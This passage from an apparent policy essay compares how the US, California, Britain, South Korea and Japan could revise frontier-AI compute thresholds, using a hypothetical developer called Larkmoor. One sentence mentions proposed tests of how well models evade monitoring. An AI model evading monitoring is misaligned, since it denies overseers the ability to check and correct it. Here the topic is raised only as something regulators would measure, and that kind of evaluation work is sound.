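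Supporters can answer that the law is new and that companies need time to learn their duties before officials punish them. *AWS Calls Korea's AI Basic Act a Reference for Global Regulation* (Shim, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business praised the choice to spend the first year on guidance instead of punishment, though Amazon is not neutral, since it sells AI services in Korea. The argument also addresses only part of Min's criticism, because even after a grace period ends, a fine of 30 million won will be negligible for a large developer unless parliament raises it.

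The ministry's budget makes the promise of working brakes less convincing. It plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference, according to figures that the Democratic legislator Lee Ju-hee obtained (Park, *Safety Budget Trails Performance and Infrastructure 224-Fold*, 2026). Some gap is expected because data centres cost far more than safety researchers, but the smaller sum has to cover all of the ministry's work on safety and trust, including the experts it would need to judge the results that developers submit.

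ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that compute is a poor predictor of risk and that the high-impact duties produce too much paperwork. It wants to drop the compute criterion, authorise the AI Safety Institute to test systems after deployment and have it publish the findings. This would give the ministry better evidence about systems already in use, but testing after deployment would come too late for a model that could do serious harm in its first weeks.

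### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. Most of its 28 articles direct public bodies to support research, share computing facilities, train specialists and educate the public (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025, the government's English version). The Act has no compute threshold, no category for frontier models and no penalties.

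Japan's AI Promotion Act creates a strategic headquarters made up of the entire Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, which the prime minister takes to the Cabinet for a decision. The Cabinet can change the plan in the same way, without a vote in parliament.

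Japan's Cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. According to the OECD, its principles include promoting innovation while reducing risks and responding quickly and flexibly to change. The plan directs the government's own work and does not bind developers.

Article 13 also requires the government to write guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. Those norms include the code of conduct for advanced AI developers that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 under Japan's leadership. Companies can choose how closely to follow the guidelines.

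Decrees play almost no part in the Japanese Act, although commentators often group Japan with South Korea. Article 28 lets the Cabinet make orders only on matters concerning the headquarters. The Cabinet could use such an order to reorganise the headquarters' staff, but not to set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or make Larkmoor test a model. Japan therefore has principles, plans and guidelines, and a binding duty for developers would need a new Act or a power in another law.

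The Act's strongest wording for companies is in article 7, under which they should try to use AI actively but "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that, judging by discussions in parliament, the Act probably applies to foreign companies too.

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes official guidance depend on voluntary cooperation and forbids officials to treat a company badly for not following it. The requirement that companies "must cooperate" is therefore much weaker than it sounds, at least when the measure is advice. Refusing might still embarrass a company or hurt its chances of government work.

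### What could Japan do after a serious incident?

Suppose a customer used Larkmoor's model to break into the network of a hospital in Osaka. Under article 16, the government is to analyse cases in which the wrongful use of AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and consider how to respond. It could then give Larkmoor guidance or advice and warn other hospitals. The strategic headquarters could also ask Larkmoor for help with its inquiry. The Act would not let officials demand the model's weights, fine the company or make it withdraw the model.

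Other laws would still apply. The police could pursue the hacker, and the data protection regulator could examine how the hospital protected its patients' records. Both would act after the attack and would deal mainly with the hacker and the hospital.

Japan used this approach in January 2026, when its Cabinet Office asked the social network X to improve its safeguards after users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform, made sexualised images of real people. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider other options, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve. Such a request can work quickly when a company fears for its reputation, but the minister could not back it with a penalty under the AI Promotion Act.

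### Why did Japan choose this form?

Japan had considered a stricter approach. In early 2024 the government signalled that it preferred strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That February a working group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law under which the state would designate the developers of the largest models. Those developers would have had to test their models and report to the government or face penalties.

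By 2025 Japan's government was more worried about falling behind in AI. The OECD's account of the AI Promotion Act attributes it to delays in developing and using AI in Japan and to public concern about the risks. In Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, officials say they want Japan to become the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the Act an "innovation-first" blueprint.

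Japanese scholars and officials had also developed a theory to support such laws, which Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University, a former economy ministry official, calls agile governance. The government sets goals, companies choose how to meet them, and everyone involved keeps reviewing the results. Like the case for a rulemaking agency, the theory rests on how quickly technology changes. A government expert group applied similar reasoning in February 2025, when it recommended new legal restrictions only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work.

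One objection is that companies decide whether to meet the goals as well as how. Agile governance depends on honest reports from developers, but the AI Promotion Act gives officials no power to check those reports. Supporters reply that existing laws on crime, copyright and personal data punish many harms, and that Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance even without penalties.

That reply is convincing for a Japanese bank or carmaker, which deals with regulators regularly and wants to stay on good terms with them. It is weaker for an American or Chinese developer, particularly one that publishes its model weights and has no office in Japan. South Korea at least requires large foreign companies to appoint a contact for the ministry, while the Japanese Act has no such rule.

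The Act's review clause requires the government to reconsider the law in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and then to take any necessary measures, but it sets no deadline. If ministers decided during a serious incident that they needed power to inspect a model or stop its release, they would have to ask parliament for it.

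## How do the two models compare when a rule has to change?

South Korea could probably lower an outdated compute threshold by decree in two to five months. A US agency with rulemaking power would need about a year at best, about as long as California's legislature needs to amend its frontier AI law. Japan could revise a guideline sooner, but developers would not have to follow it. These estimates are based on how long each government took with comparable rules. None of them had lowered a frontier compute threshold by early December 2026, and no frontier AI regulator with rulemaking power has operated in the US or Britain.

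### Why the threshold needs changing

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the statement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories limit themselves partly by how well a model predicts text before its later training stages.

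California, New York, South Korea and the FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10²⁶. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. California's SB 53 also counts that stage, so the figure and the legal threshold measure the same thing.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the threshold still covers the most capable models but misses those slightly behind them. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53, so Anthropic would remain covered but would not have to report on its smaller models. A rival that kept every model below the threshold would have no such obligations. California's legislators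 partly anticipated this, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so more models exceed a fixed threshold. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models with that ability can fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let officials respond only to the first trend, because they could raise its thresholds but never lower them.

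Anthropic recommended in June that governments cut the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its present level, according to the Liberty Times' *AI Need Not Just Pile Up Chips to Get Stronger* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese newspaper. How long would that repair last? Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the time before a developer could do with 10²⁵ FLOP what takes 10²⁶ today is:

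log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months

Their range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, would put it anywhere between 17 and 47 months. The largest developers may be at the fast end, because many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A single annual discount written into law would therefore fit some companies badly.

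### Would a lower number be enough?

Some capability gains barely show up in the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same text-prediction scores after that stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Under a threshold that counted only the first stage, the weaker model could rank as more dangerous.

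*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier model below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or let a model use more computing power when it answers. The last method adds no training compute, so lowering the threshold cannot reliably catch it.

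Legislators could use a trigger other than compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill based on spending, which would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model. Anthropic wants to combine outside evaluators working inside the laboratories with tests of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

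The criteria on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page show why compute has lasted so long as a threshold. A developer can apply it before training, and the arithmetic is simple. Outsiders find compute harder to verify because governments still rely on developers' own figures.

Suppose Larkmoor's next model takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is more capable than its predecessor, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶. On 4 January 2027, officials in each country decide that the threshold should fall to 10²⁵ FLOP.

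### A US agency with rulemaking power

The agency's head would decide, assuming Congress had given the agency power to raise or lower the threshold. Staff would draft the change and its reasons, send them to the White House for review, publish the draft, answer the comments and issue a final rule.

Suppose the agency matched the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's faster recent rules, with a 56-day White House review and almost seven months from proposal to final text. With two months for drafting and the usual wait before a rule takes effect, the rule would cover Larkmoor in about January 2028, with about 15 of the new line's 27 useful months remaining. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took two and a half years on average. At that pace, the new line would be out of date three months before officials finished the rule.

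The White House could hold up the draft. Larkmoor could sue, and a court might suspend the rule while it heard the case. Congress could also cancel a new rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, through a resolution that can't be filibustered in the Senate but normally needs the president's signature.

If Larkmoor ignored the finished rule, the consequences would depend on the statute. The Senate's 2024 bill, for instance, provided for fines of up to $1 million a day. The agency could save a lot of time if its statute also let it designate models one at a time. It would then have to justify a decision about Larkmoor's model, with notice and a hearing, instead of rewriting the rule for everyone.

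### A US statute that fixes the number

In California, the legislature has to make the change. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If a bill based on them moved as fast as SB 53 did, the lower threshold would apply to Larkmoor from 1 January 2028.

This is about as fast as the federal agency's best case. A bill with an urgency clause can move faster but needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Either chamber or the governor, who will be Gavin Newsom's successor by then, could block the change. Congress could displace the law altogether. The revised FRONTIER Act published in November would set a federal floor for AI legislation (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).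 A floor suggests that states could still go further.

Larkmoor can legally say nothing about its new model until the amendment takes effect. After that, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The one-year estimate is a guess that assumes legislators are willing to act, and Newsom's administration has given them much more to debate. In November it recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent checks during training and after release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A change to one number could pass quickly on its own but take longer as part of such a package.

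### A British minister or regulator

Britain has no threshold to lower, so suppose that Parliament had already passed an Act letting a minister set one by statutory instrument, with both Houses voting on each change.

The Online Safety Act is a close precedent, because ministers had to set the user numbers at which a large platform takes on extra duties. Ofcom published its advice in March 2024. Ministers laid the draft regulations before Parliament that December, both Houses approved them, and they took effect on 27 February 2025. The process took 11 months, including a general election and a change of government, but the parliamentary stage took only ten weeks. If the process took 11 months again, Larkmoor would be covered by December 2027, or possibly sooner without an election.

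The minister could decline to act, which is the most likely way for such a change to fail. Either House could reject the instrument, though that is rare. Larkmoor could ask a court to quash it, as the Wikimedia Foundation tried to do with the platform thresholds, but the High Court dismissed that case in August 2025.

If Parliament let a regulator's board write the rule, the minister and both Houses would no longer have a role in the process. A short consultation and a board vote might take six months, although no frontier AI case supports that estimate. Penalties could be severe if Parliament copied Ofcom's maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue. But starting from December 2026, with the business secretary opposed even to compulsory testing, passing the Act itself would take longer than all the steps after it.

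### A Korean decree

South Korea's threshold is in a presidential decree, so the president can lower it after the Cabinet discusses the change. The science ministry would write the draft and normally publish it for at least 40 days. A committee that reviews new regulatory burdens would examine it, and so would the ministry that checks the wording of legislation.

The government has already done this quickly. Its 2026 amendments to the same decree took two months from draft to effect, though they mostly widened public support for AI users and few companies had a reason to object. The original decree, which imposed duties, took more than four months from the September 2025 draft. Larkmoor could therefore expect the new threshold between March and June 2027, with 22 to 25 months of the repair left.

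The existing decree also suits a low compute threshold, because its other two conditions, on cutting-edge technology and fundamental rights, would exclude many ordinary models. The government could even lower the threshold to 10²⁴ and rely mostly on those conditions to decide which models are covered. It could not switch to a pure capability test, because the Act itself defines the duty by training compute.

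The National Assembly does not vote on decrees, although it can override them with an Act. The main obstacle would be the government, whose science minister opposes slowing AI down.

If Larkmoor did nothing, the minister could order it to comply and fine it about $20,000 for refusing, but only an order to stop the service would be a real threat.

### A Japanese plan or guideline

Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no threshold either. The nearest equivalent would be a request in the government's guidelines that companies test any model that matches the most capable ones, whatever its training compute. Officials could draft the request, consult experts and publish it without a vote in parliament. The Cabinet could give it more political weight by adding it to the AI Basic Plan, which binds only the government.

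Two Japanese ministries published AI guidelines for business in April 2024 and had updated them twice by the end of March 2025. Japan's first Basic Plan came less than four months after the Act took full effect. A short addition to a guideline might therefore take one to four months, and it could describe a dangerous capability directly, which the Korean decree cannot.

Ministers could block the addition by disagreeing among themselves. Developers would have little reason to fight the addition, because Larkmoor could lawfully ignore it. If it did, officials could advise Larkmoor, ask for its cooperation and tell the public that it had refused.

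### Speed, staff, independence and force

The table compares the five arrangements. The American agency and the British Act are hypothetical, so their rows depend on what legislators would put in each statute.

| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise and staff | Independence from the government | Force against an unwilling developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency | About a year at best | Could start from CAISI, which reportedly has $10 million a year | Depends on the statute and the Supreme Court | Potentially large fines and stop orders |
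| California statute | About a year | A general technology department advises legislators | Legislators decide, but the governor can veto | Up to $1 million per violation |
| British minister or regulator | Six to eleven months after an Act | Could draw on AISI, which has about eight times CAISI's budget | Low for a minister; higher for a regulator's board | Potentially a share of worldwide revenue |
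| Korean decree | Two to five months | Science ministry and its safety institute; under $20 million or so planned for safety and trust in 2027 | None, since the president and ministers decide | Corrective orders, with a fine of about $20,000 |
| Japanese guideline | One to four months | Cabinet officials and outside experts | None, since the prime minister and Cabinet decide | Advice and publicity |

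The strongest entries in the last column are also the least tested. Nobody has seen how an American or British frontier regulator would use a power to stop a release, or how hard a developer would fight it. South Korea and Japan have enacted their laws but have little experience applying them. South Korea has promised not to use most of its enforcement powers before 22 January 2027, and Japan's best-known request, to X about sexualised images, did not concern catastrophic risk.

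The staffing column is easier to check, and it shows a weakness in every arrangement except perhaps the British one. Lowering the threshold would cover more models and produce more safety reports for staff to read. Hiring and training model evaluators would take longer than the two months a ministry needs to change the threshold.

The European Commission may provide evidence sooner than any of the five. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that it can update its own threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. Since the EU's threshold is already 10²⁵, it would cover Larkmoor's new model without any change.

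### Is the East Asian form more flexible?

On speed alone, yes. But much of the difference disappears when the instruments being compared have the same force.

Japan's guideline should be compared with other voluntary guidance. CAISI and AISI can also publish advice in weeks, and developers can ignore that too. Japan would need an Act to bind Larkmoor. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act three months after the government submitted it on 28 February 2025, which was faster than any American rule in this comparison. But that Act had no penalties, and a compulsory threshold would meet more resistance.

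Like a British statutory instrument, the Korean decree is a binding rule that ministers make under an Act. The decree is faster mainly because parliament does not have to approve it, and Britain could get most of that speed by choosing the negative procedure. South Korea's speed advantage over the United States is larger, because American agencies must answer significant comments and usually expect a lawsuit. Even a statute can pass quickly where the government controls parliament. In April 2025, the British Parliament took one day to pass an Act that let the government take control of a steelworks.

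A decree also has to stay within its parent Act. The drafters foresaw that the compute figure would become outdated, and the Korean government could lower it by decree at any time. But it would need the National Assembly to raise the maximum fine, ban a release that is too dangerous, or cover a model because of the computing power it uses when answering.

A government that can lower a threshold in two months can raise it just as quickly. California's fixed number is slow to correct, but a company cannot get it changed by persuading one minister. So far, Korean officials have used their discretion mostly to keep the law narrow. That is a fair policy choice for a country trying to catch up, but it is a poor test of whether they would tighten the rules in time.

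### What each side could borrow

American legislators could follow South Korea by imposing the duty in statute and leaving the threshold to a rule. To keep some control, Congress or a state legislature could set a range, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and let the agency raise or lower the threshold within it. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure, would similarly let its commission adjust a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by regulation. A company could also meet the measure's size test through its valuation, the capital it has raised, its research spending, its revenue or its staff.

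The second condition in the Korean decree is worth copying too. With a low compute threshold, a developer knows before training that it may be covered, and a test of the finished model then determines whether the heavier duties apply. Larkmoor would have to register at 10²⁵ but might have few further duties if its model proved ordinary. Using both triggers addresses the weakness of each better than using either alone, although it still misses a danger that appears during training.

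A Western agency could adopt Japan's practice of revising guidance while a binding rule is still pending. Larkmoor would learn early what officials were likely to require, and a careful developer could start preparing at once. The agency would have to keep its guidance distinct from its binding rules, because an American court may strike down guidance that officials enforce as if it were a rule.

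South Korea could adopt a rule like the one in California's SB 53, which requires a published recommendation about the law's definitions every year. The science ministry would then have to explain in public why it had left the threshold at 10²⁶. Fines tied to revenue would make corrective orders harder to ignore, and a safety institute with its own board could warn that a model was dangerous even when the minister would rather it didn't. Parliament would have to pass legislation for the fines, and probably for the board.

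Japan has more to gain from disclosure than from a threshold. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which acting early risks bad rules and waiting leaves people exposed. The law requires developers to produce evidence about the risks but lets them choose most of their own precautions. This is close to Japan's theory of agile governance, but it adds a legal duty to report. Larkmoor could still decide how to test its model, but it would have to tell officials in Tokyo what it found.
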